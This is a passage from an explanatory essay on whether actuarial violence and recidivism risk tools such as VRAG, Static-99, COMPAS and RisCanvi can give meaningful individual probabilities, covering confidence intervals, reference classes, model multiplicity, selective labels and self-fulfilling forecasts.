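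In 2010, R. Karl Hanson and Philip Howard added another objection, that a wide interval for one person doesn't show that a test is bad. A person either reoffends or doesn't, so a range that has to cover 95% of the possible outcomes must include both, unless the chance of reoffending is below 5% or above 95%. They imagined a test that perfectly sorted offenders into two groups, one with a 94% chance of reoffending and the other with a 6% chance. Such a test would transform the prison system, but every person in both groups would have the same interval, from 0 to 1. The same would be true of two patients whom a psychiatrist called "high risk" and "low risk" without giving any numbers.

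The VRAG's developers, Harris, Rice and Quinsey, also replied, in *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* (2008). They argued that the right measure of precision for an individual is how much that person's score would vary if it were taken again. By that measure, they said, the chance of putting someone more than one category away from the right one was less than 5%. They also cited more than 40 evaluations of the VRAG and a related tool, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries. In their view, a clinician deciding whether to release a patient can't avoid judging risk, and refusing to use the best evidence would lead to more victims, more needless confinement, or both.

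Hart and his colleagues were asking what Jones's chance of violence is if he belongs in category 5. As they pointed out in their reply, their critics' figure for scoring errors doesn't really answer that question, because it concerns whether he belongs in the category at all.

Their complaint about overlap between the groups was more reasonable than their intervals for individuals. Because the intervals for neighbouring categories overlap, they thought the data supported only three distinct levels of risk on the VRAG and two on Static-99. But they had calculated each interval separately, ignoring the steady rise in violence from one category to the next. Imrey and Dawid fitted a model that used this trend and could distinguish five levels on the VRAG and four on Static-99. The extra precision depends on assuming that risk rises smoothly with the score, which seems plausible here. A larger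 sample would also narrow the intervals, without that assumption.

### The study of 90 offenders

Hart and his colleagues admitted that their use of Wilson's formula had problems, but they blamed the tools' developers for not using statistical methods that would have allowed a better calculation. They maintained that their conclusion still held because the margins of error for individuals were "either large, unknown, or incalculable", a phrase Mossman quotes from a later paper.

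Cooke and Michie tried again in 2010 with data on 255 offenders. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several facts at once. Imrey and Dawid found that the analysis relied on a formula for outcomes such as weight, which can vary continuously around an average. The formula doesn't apply to reoffending, which either happens or doesn't.

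*Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates* (Hart and Cooke, 2013) used data on 90 men convicted of sexual offences. Over an average of 4.2 years, 16 had a new investigation, charge or conviction for a sexual offence. Hart and Cooke built a small risk tool from four scores for each man and calculated an interval around each man's estimated risk. The tool predicted reoffending in the group as a whole, but the intervals overlapped completely among the men it ranked as high-risk, completely among the rest, and almost completely between those two groups. They concluded that such tools can't estimate a person's probability of violence with reasonable precision unless scientists learn much more about the causes of violence.

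This time the intervals were valid, but Imrey and Dawid checked the published computer code and found that the intervals were for groups. Each gave a plausible range for the average risk of all men with a particular score. The intervals were wide because the researchers had estimated the effects of four variables from only 16 reoffenders, and more data would narrow them. Their width is a good reason not to build a risk tool from 90 people, but it isn't evidence that a score can't be applied to an individual.

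### Two groups with the same rate

Hart and his colleagues were right about one thing, which is that nobody can calculate a margin of error for Jones's own chance of violence. To see why, suppose that 35% of the people in a very large category will be violent. There are at least two ways this could come about:

- Everyone in the category has a 35% chance of being violent.
- Of every 100 people, 35 are certain to be violent and 65 are certain not to be.

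These are very different groups of people. In the first group, chance events after release decide who becomes violent. In the second, everyone's future is already settled. Now suppose a researcher picks two people at random from the category and follows them:

| Result | Everyone has a 35% chance | 35% certain, 65% never |
|---|---|---|
| Both violent | 12% | 12% |
| One violent | 46% | 46% |
| Neither violent | 42% | 42% |

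The probabilities are the same because each person picked has a 35% chance of turning out violent either way. In the second group, that chance comes from whom the researcher happens to pick. Following two million people instead of two wouldn't help tell the groups apart. The rate would also be 35% if half the category had a 10% chance and the other half had a 60% chance, and the results would again look the same. Imrey and Dawid, who give a version of this example with a rate of 60%, conclude that one outcome per person contains no information about how individual risks vary within a group.

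Researchers could tell the two groups apart if they could watch the same people over five separate periods. Those in the second group would be violent every time or never, while most of those in the first would have mixed records. Doctors can do this with migraines or epileptic seizures. Some researchers have come close with violence by interviewing 132 mentally ill people every week. But a court can't release Jones five times under the same conditions to see how often he attacks someone.

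The interval for a group's rate can be narrow even when its members differ greatly. Hanson and Howard give the example of a bin holding equal numbers of coins from two faulty machines. Coins from one machine land heads 60% of the time, and coins from the other land heads 40% of the time. In 10,000 flips, about 50% would land heads, with a margin of error of one percentage point, even though no coin in the bin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

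A psychiatrist who interviews Jones for a week can't observe his chance of violence either, though the interview may turn up facts that put Jones in a narrower group. Imrey and Dawid point out that courts would have to give up every kind of risk assessment if they insisted on a margin of error for each person's own risk.

### The penny jars

People often have good reason to act on a group's rate without knowing more about the individual. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996), whom both sides cited in the 2008 exchange, imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers. One has a single bullet in its six chambers and the other has five. The choice of revolver clearly matters, even though the prisoner will pull the trigger only once.

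The revolver example is simpler than a court's problem, because the prisoner knows how many bullets there are, while a court has to estimate the rate from past cases. Mossman therefore imagines two sisters, Mary and Kathy, who inherit nine large jars of pennies. Each evening a relative draws pennies at random, putting each one back, and the sisters bet on whether each penny came from the Denver mint. A ticket pays $1 for a Denver penny and nothing otherwise. One sister names a price, and the other decides whether to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

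Kathy can sell Mary a ticket if Mary's price is too high and buy one from her if it is too low, so Mary's safest price is her best estimate of the share of Denver pennies in the jar. Mossman gives the jars the same numbers as the VRAG categories, so 41 of 116 draws from the fifth jar have produced Denver pennies, and a fair ticket costs about 35 cents.

Mary doesn't know where the next penny will come from or exactly what the jar contains. The true share could easily be 30% or 40%. But if Kathy offers to sell her a ticket for 10 cents, she should buy it, because it's worth about 35 cents. If she thought she knew only that the chance was between 3% and 91%, she would have no good way to decide whether to buy or sell at 10 cents, or at 80.

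The jars also help with the problem of the two groups. Every penny in a jar already comes from Denver or doesn't, just as in one of the groups 35% of people are certain to be violent and the rest never will be. If each penny were instead blank and a machine gave it a Denver mark with a probability of 35%, the fair price would still be 35 cents. Mary can make a sensible bet without knowing which description is right.

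Extra information can change the price, though. Kathy knows from her aunt that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily over the years, so she uses the results from all nine jars to estimate the share in each one. Her price for the fourth jar is about 20 cents. Mary has seen the same draws but treats each jar separately, and her price is 17 cents. The price depends on both the jar and what each sister knows, and a court that learned something new about Jones would have to revise its estimate in the same way. Grove and Meehl accept that choosing which group to put a person in is "a real problem, not a fallacious objection".

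The sisters' next penny comes from the same well-mixed jar as all the earlier ones, but Jones may live in a different country and decade from the people who supplied the 35%. Mossman concedes that people with the same score reoffend at different rates in different places. If the 35% comes from a population that reoffends at a different rate from Jones's, estimating it precisely won't help a court much.

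Medical research gives some idea of how large this problem can be. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) built 59,400 statistical models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was cancerous. They varied the type of model, the handling of the data and the hospital that supplied the patients, and applied every model to the same 100 women. When they varied only the random sample of 10,000 patients used to build a model, the middle 95% of a typical woman's estimates spanned about 4 percentage points. When they varied everything, that range averaged 39 points, and for one woman it was 99. On average, 11% of the models put a woman on the opposite side of the treatment threshold from the majority.

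These models performed well, with an average AUC of 0.92 or higher, compared with a median of 0.68 for the violence tools in the review described earlier. Part of the spread comes from using patients from different hospitals, but a court does much the same thing when it uses a tool from another state. The confidence interval in a tool's manual usually accounts only for sampling error, so it can make one person's estimate look far more certain than it is. In this respect, Hart and his colleagues had good reason to distrust individual estimates, even though their calculation was wrong. Barreñada and colleagues still recommend using models that lead to better decisions across all patients, as long as doctors treat the result as one input and tell patients how uncertain it is.

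### Deciding with a group rate

Suppose a law allowed a court to confine anyone whose chance of violence was above 50%. If the VRAG rates applied to the local population, people in category 5 should go free, because even the top of the group's interval is 44%. People in category 8 would qualify, because the bottom of the interval is 58%. Category 7 is less clear, because its rate is 55% but its interval runs from 44% to 66%. Mossman and Sellke argue that the court should still use the best estimate, 55%, while accepting that a better study might have put the category below 50%.

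The court could follow this rule without knowing whether the people in a category all have the same risk. On average, the rule would prevent as much violence and confine as many harmless people whether everyone in category 7 had a 55% risk or 55% of them were certain to be violent and the rest never would be. The group's rate is enough for choosing a policy that works well over many cases, and it's also the best guide to one case when the court has no other relevant information.

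Whether the rate satisfies the law depends on what the law requires. Some American states allow the confinement of sexual offenders who are "likely to engage in acts of sexual violence". Mossman reads this as requiring a probability, which a well-chosen group rate can provide. If a law instead required proof that Jones himself differs from the harmless people with the same score, the rate couldn't provide that proof. Mossman also agrees with readers who object to confining people on the principles of rational betting, but he regards this as a moral or legal objection that confidence intervals can't settle.

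In the VRAG study, 22 of the 29 people in category 8, or 76%, were violent again. If a court had confined all 29 under the imaginary law, that rate would have been its reason in every case. Seven of the 29 did nothing violent during the follow-up, but the court could not have identified them from their category.

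## Does each person have one true risk that better data could find?

The court in the VRAG example couldn't tell the seven harmless people in category 8 from the other 22, but more information about each person might have helped. Each extra fact puts a person in a narrower group with its own rate. It's natural to hope that with enough facts the rate would settle on the person's true risk.

Suppose a 26-year-old Spanish woman called Laia is about to leave a prison in Catalonia. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, compiled records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. They counted how many people went back to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. Laia belongs to several groups in these records:

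| Group | Releases | Returned to prison |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,542 | 39% |
| People under 30 | 3,493 | 50% |
| Women | 655 | 47% |
| Spanish nationals | 11,785 | 37% |

All four rates are correct, and nothing in the records makes any one of them Laia's own risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of similar people whose rate is used to estimate one person's risk.

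Combining the facts narrows the group to young Spanish women, which would contain about 88 releases if the women had the same mix of ages and nationalities as everyone else. A rate of 47% based on 88 releases has a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 57%. Age, sex and nationality also leave out much about Laia. RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons use, records 43 facts about each person. Even if each fact had only two possible values, there would be about 8.8 trillion combinations, so nearly everyone would be alone in their group.

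Statisticians get around this by assuming how the facts combine. If being young adds the same number of points to everybody's score, the records of young men can help to estimate how much it adds to Laia's. The model produces a single figure for her, but it depends on that assumption. A model in which youth matters less for women might fit the records about as well and give her a lower risk.

### One man, several risks

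Glancy (2006), in *Caveat Usare*, describes a Canadian man who had sexually assaulted, or tried to assault, five women and girls within a year and a half. Five assessors, including Glancy, examined his case between 1993 and 2005, the last two for a hearing that could lead to an indefinite sentence. Four of the tools they used gave percentages:

| Tool | Chance of reoffending, according to different assessors |
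|---|---|
| RRASOR | 7.6%, 11.2% |
| Static-99 | 10%, 19%, 52% |
| VRAG | 35% |
| SORAG | 76%, 80% |

The gap between 7.6% and 80% exists partly because the tools predict different outcomes over different follow-up periods. The RRASOR and Static-99 predict new sexual offences, while the VRAG and SORAG predict violence more generally.

Much of the rest came from mistakes. Static-99's table of rates doesn't include 10%, and Glancy thinks the assessor misread the instructions. To reach 52%, another assessor must have counted the man's first four convictions, and three charges he was acquitted of, as earlier offences. But the four convictions were for the same series of attacks as the fifth, which a court dealt with ten years later. Counting those four as earlier offences raises the RRASOR score from 1 to 4 and the five-year rate from 7.6% to 32.7%.

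Glancy notes that the assessors' clinical opinions, which all fell between moderate and high risk, agreed better than the scores did. But that range is so wide that it would have been hard for them to disagree.

Tools can disagree even without scoring mistakes. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021) compared the Static-99R, a revised Static-99, with another tool, the VRS-SO. Both use a five-level scale that the Council of State Governments designed so that each level would mean the same thing on any tool. Among 1,404 men from treatment programmes for sexual offending, the two tools agreed on the level in just over a third of cases. Two unrelated tools would agree about as often by chance if each put half of the men in the middle level, 20% in each level next to it and 5% at each end, although the men in this study may have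 had a different spread.

Both tools may still be useful. According to *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction* (2011), each of the three tools improves on the others' predictions, so each must contain some information the others lack.

Even one score on one tool can correspond to several risks. The original Static-99 rates came from three Canadian samples and one British one, mostly of men released in the 1970s. Men with the same scores in newer samples reoffended at different rates, so the developers published new tables. Sreenivasan, Weinberger and colleagues (2010), in *Alice In Actuarial-Land*, invented a 62-year-old man, Mr X, with a long record of violent rapes, and looked up his score in several tables:

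| Comparison group | New sexual offence within five years |
|---|---|
| Original samples | 39% |
| Untreated high-risk offenders | 32.7% |
| Newer combined samples | 27% |
| Treated offenders | 17.4% |
| Offenders aged 60 or over | 9.1% |

The developers had told evaluators to stop using the original rates, but the remaining rates still range from 9.1% to 32.7%. Mr X is over 60, has a terrible record and has completed treatment, so he could reasonably be placed in more than one of these groups. Also, 13 of the samples counted new charges, while 15 counted convictions, which are rarer. The developers advised evaluators to use professional judgement to choose a group.

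Sreenivasan and colleagues think this shows that clinical judgement deserves more weight. But a clinician who calls Mr X dangerous is also comparing him with other men, and nobody can look up which ones. Letting evaluators choose the comparison group also leaves room for bias. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes signs that evaluators report and interpret scores in ways that favour the side that hired them.

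The VRAG has a similar problem. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* found that its stated probabilities didn't match the rates in a complete group of forensic patients. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* found that a revised version ranked people in Alberta well but overestimated their risk, even in the lowest categories. The Alberta study counted only convictions, while the tool's figures also included charges and some returns to hospital, which may explain part of the overestimate.

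### Dawid on individual risk

In 2017 the statistician Philip Dawid asked what one person's risk means. In some theories, a probability describes a group, so a 35% risk of violence means that 35 out of every 100 such people are violent. In others, it describes a single case, as either somebody's degree of belief or a physical tendency. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses Dawid's distinction between reasoning from the group to the individual and from the individual to the group.

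A forecaster can start from a group, counting outcomes among people like Laia and giving her their rate. This works if they are identical to her in every relevant way, but no two people are. For someone who treats probability as a degree of belief, it is enough that the forecaster has no information that distinguishes Laia from the others. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable. But a forecaster who has read her file does have such information.

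Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be his own failure rate on other exams, or other students' failure rate on this one. Both are reasonable, but they will usually differ, and neither uses everything the forecaster knows about Karl and the exam.

As more facts about a person are added, the rate among people who share those facts might eventually stop changing. Dawid calls that stable rate the "deep" risk. He sees no particular reason to expect one, and it would be hard to check, because the group shrinks with every fact until only one person is left. With enough detail about how someone tosses a coin, even the chance of heads might become 0 or 1.

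Dawid then tries starting from the individual. The forecaster gives each person a probability, by any method at all, and compares the forecasts with what happens. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the forecasts, and let each outcome e be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest test is whether the averages match over a large number N of cases:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) ÷ N ≈ (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) ÷ N

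This test is too easy. In a place where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain would pass. Dawid requires the averages to match in subsets of the cases too. This forecaster fails on the subset made up of every second day, because it rains on all of those days or none of them. In the strictest version, the averages must match in every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

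Dawid showed in the 1980s that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass all of these tests, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the cases continue, even if they use completely different methods. So in a sense, there is a correct set of individual risks after all.

But this result doesn't establish one true risk for Laia, because it only holds in the long run. A forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts, including Laia's, and still pass the tests. There is also usually no way to compute the correct forecasts, and no forecasting rule is guaranteed to pass the tests whatever happens.

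Whether a forecast is correct also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose 40% is the correct forecast for a large group of prisoners when the forecaster knows only their age and criminal record. A psychologist who also knows about their drug use might correctly give half of them 20% and the other half 60%. Someone who knew everything about their brains and circumstances might give each either 0% or 100%. The 40% would still be correct for anyone who knew only their age and criminal record.

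Dawid concludes that nobody has an objective risk. To assess a prisoner, he would ask himself what odds he would accept on a bet that the prisoner will be violent, given everything he knew. Other people would have reason to trust his answer if his earlier forecasts had passed tests like these. He also thinks a law could reasonably limit forecasters to a short list of facts, because valid forecasts are easier to make from simple information than from a detailed file.

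### Equally accurate models that disagree

In practice, records are limited, and equally accurate models using the same information can give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose two models are each right about seven of the same ten people. If one is wrong about Anna, Ben and Carla and the other is wrong about Dan, Eva and Femi, they disagree about six of the ten, and their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model.

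Singh and Castillo measured how serious this is for RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and the conditions of a sentence. The tool uses 20 facts that can't change, such as age at the start of criminal activity, and 23 that can, such as level of education. Singh and Castillo built simple point scales from the same 43 facts, using data on people released up to 2018, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They found 78 scales that were within one percentage point of the best one in accuracy and had similarly small differences in error rates between groups.

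Although the 78 scales weighted the facts quite differently, two scales picked at random made the same prediction about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Scales of this kind are wrong about roughly 35% of people, and at that error rate, average agreement could be as low as 54% under Singh and Castillo's formula. The real scales agreed more because they tended to be wrong about the same people, so a prediction about a prisoner can be wrong even when all 78 scales agree on it.

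Most disagreements were about people near the cut-off, whose scores were just above it on some scales and just below it on others. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A prisoner would then get the high-risk label only if all 78 scales supported it. Applying the study's error rates to 1,000 people, 290 of whom will return to prison, gives these results:

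| Method | Correctly labelled high risk | Missed | Wrongly labelled high risk | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as currently used | 46 | 244 | 37 | 55% |
| One new point scale | 241 | 49 | 305 | 44% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 200 | 90 | 197 | 50% |

The current version of RisCanvi misses 84% of the people who return to prison. Its overall accuracy is 71.5%, compared with 71.2% for the lowest-score rule and about 71% for predicting that nobody will return.

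Compared with one new scale, the lowest-score rule wrongly labels 108 fewer people but misses 41 more who return to prison. Singh and Castillo think this trade-off is fair when the score can lead to harsher treatment, because prisoners usually can't see the scoring rule and have little chance of contesting it. They accept that it reduces public safety.

Some of the rule's success may have little to do with resolving doubt. For people released between 2015 and 2018, the training data included only those who had already returned to prison, because it was too early to be sure about the others. As a result, 55% of the people in the training data had returned, compared with 29% in the test data. Singh and Castillo give this as one reason a rule that lowers scores works well. Raising the cut-off on a single scale might achieve some of the same improvement.

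Other researchers have found more disagreement between models. Singh and Castillo cite Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) and Cooper and colleagues (2024), who found it to be substantial on standard test data, including the COMPAS records. The models in those studies only had to be accurate, whereas the Catalan scales also had to have similar error rates across groups and could never lower someone's score for a worse record, which left fewer models to choose from.

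The 78 scales also all used the same type of formula and data from one prison system. In the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues, estimates for one woman varied far more when the researchers changed the hospitals and the type of model as well as the sample of patients. Singh and Castillo didn't find every possible scale, so another equally good one might give a different result for someone on whom all 78 agreed.

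### Using two models to correct each other

Roth and colleagues argue that two models can't go on disagreeing substantially about many people if their users agree on the data. They give a procedure for bringing the models together:

1. Find the people for whom model A's forecast is well above model B's, and those for whom it is well below.
2. Take a large group of one kind and measure how many of its members had the outcome.
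3. Adjust a model that was wrong about the group, so that its average forecast there is correct.
4. Repeat until the models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

Suppose model A gives 1,000 people a 50% risk, model B gives them 20%, and 300 of them reoffend. Model A is further off, so its forecasts for these people are lowered to 30%. A standard measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. By this measure, model A's average error in this group falls from 0.25 to 0.21. Each such correction reduces the error by at least some minimum amount, and the error can't go below zero, so the corrections must eventually end.

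This is compatible with the studies that found multiplicity, which compared models of a fixed type, such as point scales. A corrected model can take any form, so reaching agreement may require a model that is harder to explain to a prisoner. The researchers also count disagreements differently. With a cut-off at 50%, Singh and Castillo would count forecasts of 49% and 51% as a disagreement because they lead to opposite labels, while Roth and colleagues would treat them as nearly the same.

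The procedure guarantees that the two models' predictions will match, but not that they will be correct. Both models can give everyone in a group a 35% risk even if 35% of them are certain to offend and the rest never will. The predictions can also match because both models were trained on the same misleading arrest records.

Two corrected models may still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the last 1% in this position. They admit they can't say anything about Kasey's true risk. But because so few people are left, a court could send their cases to a panel of experts or give each of them the more favourable forecast. The second option is much like the lowest-score rule, but for 1% of people instead of 30%.

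### Would more data settle the matter?

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online and showed them short descriptions of defendants from Broward County. The recruits predicted who would reoffend about as accurately as COMPAS did. A simple formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well, although the COMPAS questionnaire covers far more.

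Research teams used much richer data in the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. The teams received thousands of facts about children in a long-running American study, collected from birth to age nine, and had to predict outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. The best predictions were poor, and only a little better than those of a simple model that used four facts. None of the outcomes was a crime, so this is only indirect evidence about reoffending, but it makes it less plausible that more facts about a person would be enough to predict it accurately.

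Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed some of the families to find out why their lives were so hard to predict. In 2024 they divided the error in such predictions into two parts. One arises when researchers miss patterns in the data because they have too few cases or a poor model. The other would remain even with the best possible model, because important facts are missing, badly measured or impossible to measure at the time.

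The size of this remaining part depends on what the forecaster knows. If 30% of a group will reoffend and nothing in the records distinguishes its members, the best forecast for each is 30%, and the average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If a new fact splits the group into halves with rates of 10% and 50%, the average squared error falls to 0.17. The limit of 0.21 applied only to forecasters who didn't have the new fact.

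The Catalan study suggests that a more sophisticated method wouldn't predict much better from the same facts. Singh and Castillo compared their point scales with CatBoost, a more flexible machine learning method. They averaged the accuracy for people who returned to prison and the accuracy for people who didn't, which came to 70% for the point scales and 71% for CatBoost. The current RisCanvi model got 55%. It learned from about one-tenth as many cases, but it also labels far fewer people as high risk, so the amount of data may not fully explain its lower score.

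New kinds of information may be more useful. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied 982 women and 1,649 men in low-security treatment facilities in the American Midwest. Residents wrote each other short notes to praise good behaviour or correct bad behaviour. The researchers used the language model BERT to turn more than 200,000 notes into lists of numbers, then used these to predict who would be back in prison within three years.

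With only the facts known when residents arrived, the AUC was barely above 0.5, the level of guessing. Adding the notes raised it to between 0.70 and 0.72. The notes residents received were at least as useful as the notes they wrote, so some of the information probably came from how other people saw the resident.

This is good evidence that an ordinary file can leave out something important. It's much weaker evidence that language models can beat existing tools, because the baseline was so poor. The researchers had each resident's total score on a 54-question survey about criminal history, work, family and drug use, but not the individual answers. An AUC of 0.72 is only slightly above the median of 0.68 in the review of violence tools described earlier.

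BERT is also old and small by today's standards, so a newer language model might find more in the same notes. But residents might write differently if they knew a computer was using their notes to judge them.

Together, these studies suggest a practical limit to the accuracy of predictions based on age, criminal record and the other facts that prisons usually collect. Anyone who promises near-certain predictions from such facts should have to explain why their tool is different. But the studies can't show whether the same limit applies to information nobody has tried, or how much of a person's future is a matter of chance.

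### Errors that better records can and can't fix

Missing information is, at least in principle, the easiest source of error to reduce. None of the tools in Glancy's case accounted for the man's apparent sexual sadism, which Glancy inferred from descriptions of the attacks. A future tool could include it if assessors could agree on when it was present.

Measurement error can make even perfect forecasts look inaccurate. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly which 100 people will commit a crime, but the police catch only 50 of them. Half of the correct predictions will look like mistakes in the records. Das and Butts (2026), in *Recidivism*, want researchers to ask whether they can measure justice outcomes accurately before relying on reoffending rates. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) also warns of problems from using such measures without addressing their limitations.

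Counting new prison sentences instead of arrests, as Catalonia does, avoids some mistakes but creates others. Courts can be so slow that a person finishes one sentence and then returns to prison for a crime committed before that sentence began. Singh and Castillo had to work with government researchers on detailed rules to exclude these cases. Bad measurement can also make a tool look better than it is. If the police watch one neighbourhood especially closely, that may make its residents' arrests easy to predict without making their crimes any easier to predict.

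Other causes of crime don't exist yet when the forecaster makes the prediction. After release, a man might find a job, start drinking again or, in Glancy's example, have a stroke that leaves him in a wheelchair. The people released in Catalonia in 2019 lived through the pandemic during their five-year follow-up, and nobody could have included that in their files when they were released. Of this group, 29% returned to prison, compared with 44% of those released from 2010 to 2014, though there may be other reasons for the difference. A forecaster can allow for the average effect of unexpected events and revise the forecast when they happen, but can't know in advance whom they will happen to.

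The person's own choices are harder to classify. If Laia hasn't yet decided whether to go back to her old friends, a researcher has no decision to record. Many choices are still predictable because people have habits and reasons, and a forecast can be accurate even if nothing forces the person to act as predicted. But if half the people with Laia's score return to prison, the data can't show whether they made free choices that nobody could have foreseen or already differed from the other half in some way the prison didn't record.

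## Does acting on a forecast hide whether it was true?

If Laia goes home, the Catalan prison service can check five years later whether she has come back. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a forecast, nobody can check it, because the defendant can't commit the predicted offence outside. The court therefore sees only two of the four possible outcomes:

| Decision | Would have a new arrest if released | Would have no new arrest if released |
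|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Court sees the arrest | Court sees that there was none |
| **Detain** | Hidden | Hidden |

Detained defendants leave the same record whether or not they were dangerous. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The US Pretrial System*, mention the public outcry when a judge releases someone whom police later arrest for murder. Nobody protests when a judge detains a harmless person, because nobody knows it has happened. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same imbalance at a company that made small loans. The company learned which borrowers failed to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, and wrongly refusing a loan mainly hurt the applicant. A judge who worries about visible mistakes therefore has a reason to detain too many people, and may never learn that they have done so.

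### Recovering some of the missing outcomes

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A "label" here is the recorded outcome that a program learns to predict, not the high-risk label that a tool gives a person.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and a judge releases 60 of them, six of whom are arrested again. The rearrest rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 40 would have been arrested, to 46%, if all of them would have been. It is 10% only if the detained defendants would have been arrested as often as the released ones. But *Man and machine* (2026) warns that judges may also detain people because of things that aren't in the data, such as how a defendant behaved in court. The 40 could then be much more dangerous than the 60, or no more dangerous if what swayed the judge was irrelevant.

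Researchers can narrow this range where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 80 |
| New arrests | 6 | 12 |

The lenient judge's 20 extra releases led to six extra arrests, a rate of 30%. This is an estimate of the arrest rate if the strict judge had released another 20 people. It depends on the lenient judge releasing everyone the strict judge would have released, and on the choice of judge affecting later arrests only through detention. It does not cover the 20 defendants whom both judges would detain.

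Researchers can test an algorithm in a similar way with a method called contraction, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes as a heuristic. They start with the 80 people the lenient judge released and let the algorithm pick 20 of them to detain. They compare the number of arrests among the remaining 60 with the six arrests among the people the strict judge released. They don't have to guess how anyone the algorithm picked would have behaved, because the lenient judge released all 80.

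A change in the rules can also reveal some of the hidden outcomes, as the court-ordered releases of "dangerous" patients did. Kentucky began releasing some people automatically, without bail money, after arrests for low-level offences. Albright's *No Money Bail, No Problems* (2025) found that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and new arrests by 0.7 points, the latter too small a rise to distinguish from chance. Most of the detention the programme eliminated had apparently prevented little crime, though this finding can't be extended to people facing serious charges.

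### When a forecast changes the outcome

Even a complete record of what released defendants do would leave out what detention does to them. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide defendants into four types, according to how they would respond to cash bail, which is money a defendant must pay to leave jail:

| Type | Without cash bail | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
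| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

An ordinary risk score predicts only whether a defendant will offend without bail. "Preventable" and "hopeless" defendants get the same high score, although bail would stop only the preventable ones from offending. "Safe" and "backlash" defendants get the same low score, although bail would lead the backlash ones to offend. Nobody can be sure which type a particular defendant is, because a judge can't try both decisions on the same person.

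In four Utah counties, Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment for some defendants but not others. In 53% of the cases where judges didn't see it, they set cash bail even though the tool would have recommended release without it. Of the defendants in those cases, 14% had a new arrest or citation within two years. Bail might have prevented some of the other 86% from being arrested or cited, so we can't conclude that the judges were mistaken about them.

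A forecast is self-defeating if people act on it and so prevent what it predicted. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that 100 prisoners each have a 50% risk of reoffending, and the prison responds by giving them all drug treatment that halves the risk. About 25 will reoffend, and researchers could later conclude that the tool exaggerated the danger, even though about 50 would have reoffended without treatment.

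A forecast is self-fulfilling if acting on it brings about what it predicted. This is more worrying, because the tool then looks accurate.

### Khosrowi and van Basshuysen on producing crime

In *Making a Murderer* (2023), the philosophers Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine an 18-year-old called Terrell, whom police arrest with drugs he meant to sell. He has no criminal record, but a forecasting tool rates him high-risk, so the judge rules out probation and sends him to prison for five years. A cellmate blackmails him there, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man for the gang. The forecast of violence comes true, but without it he might have got probation and never met the gang.

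A story like this is possible only if scores affect sentences and prison makes some people more likely to offend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite the *Loomis* case as evidence that scores affect sentences, because the judge mentioned the COMPAS result when refusing probation. The court later said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. They reply that the court should have asked whether it would have imposed the same sentence if the score had been different.

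They also worry about what tools learn from earlier sentences. Their example is blue hair, which has nothing to do with crime but which judges dislike. With some invented numbers, it works like this:

| | Blue hair | Other hair |
|---|---|---|
| Judges send to prison | 80% | 20% |
| Reoffend after prison | 50% | 50% |
| Reoffend after probation | 30% | 30% |
| **Reoffend overall** | **46%** | **34%** |

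A tool trained on these records would add points for blue hair, and a validation study would confirm that blue-haired people reoffend more. The difference would disappear if researchers compared only people with the same sentence, but membership of a violent white supremacist group would probably still predict reoffending in that comparison.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen conclude that developers should meet a standard they call "explainability-in-context". Developers should disclose how a tool weighs its facts, and also find out how its score affects sentences and how those sentences affect reoffending. The tool should then give separate forecasts for prison and for alternatives such as probation. If Terrell's risk were much higher after prison than after probation, his lawyer could use that to argue against sending him to prison.

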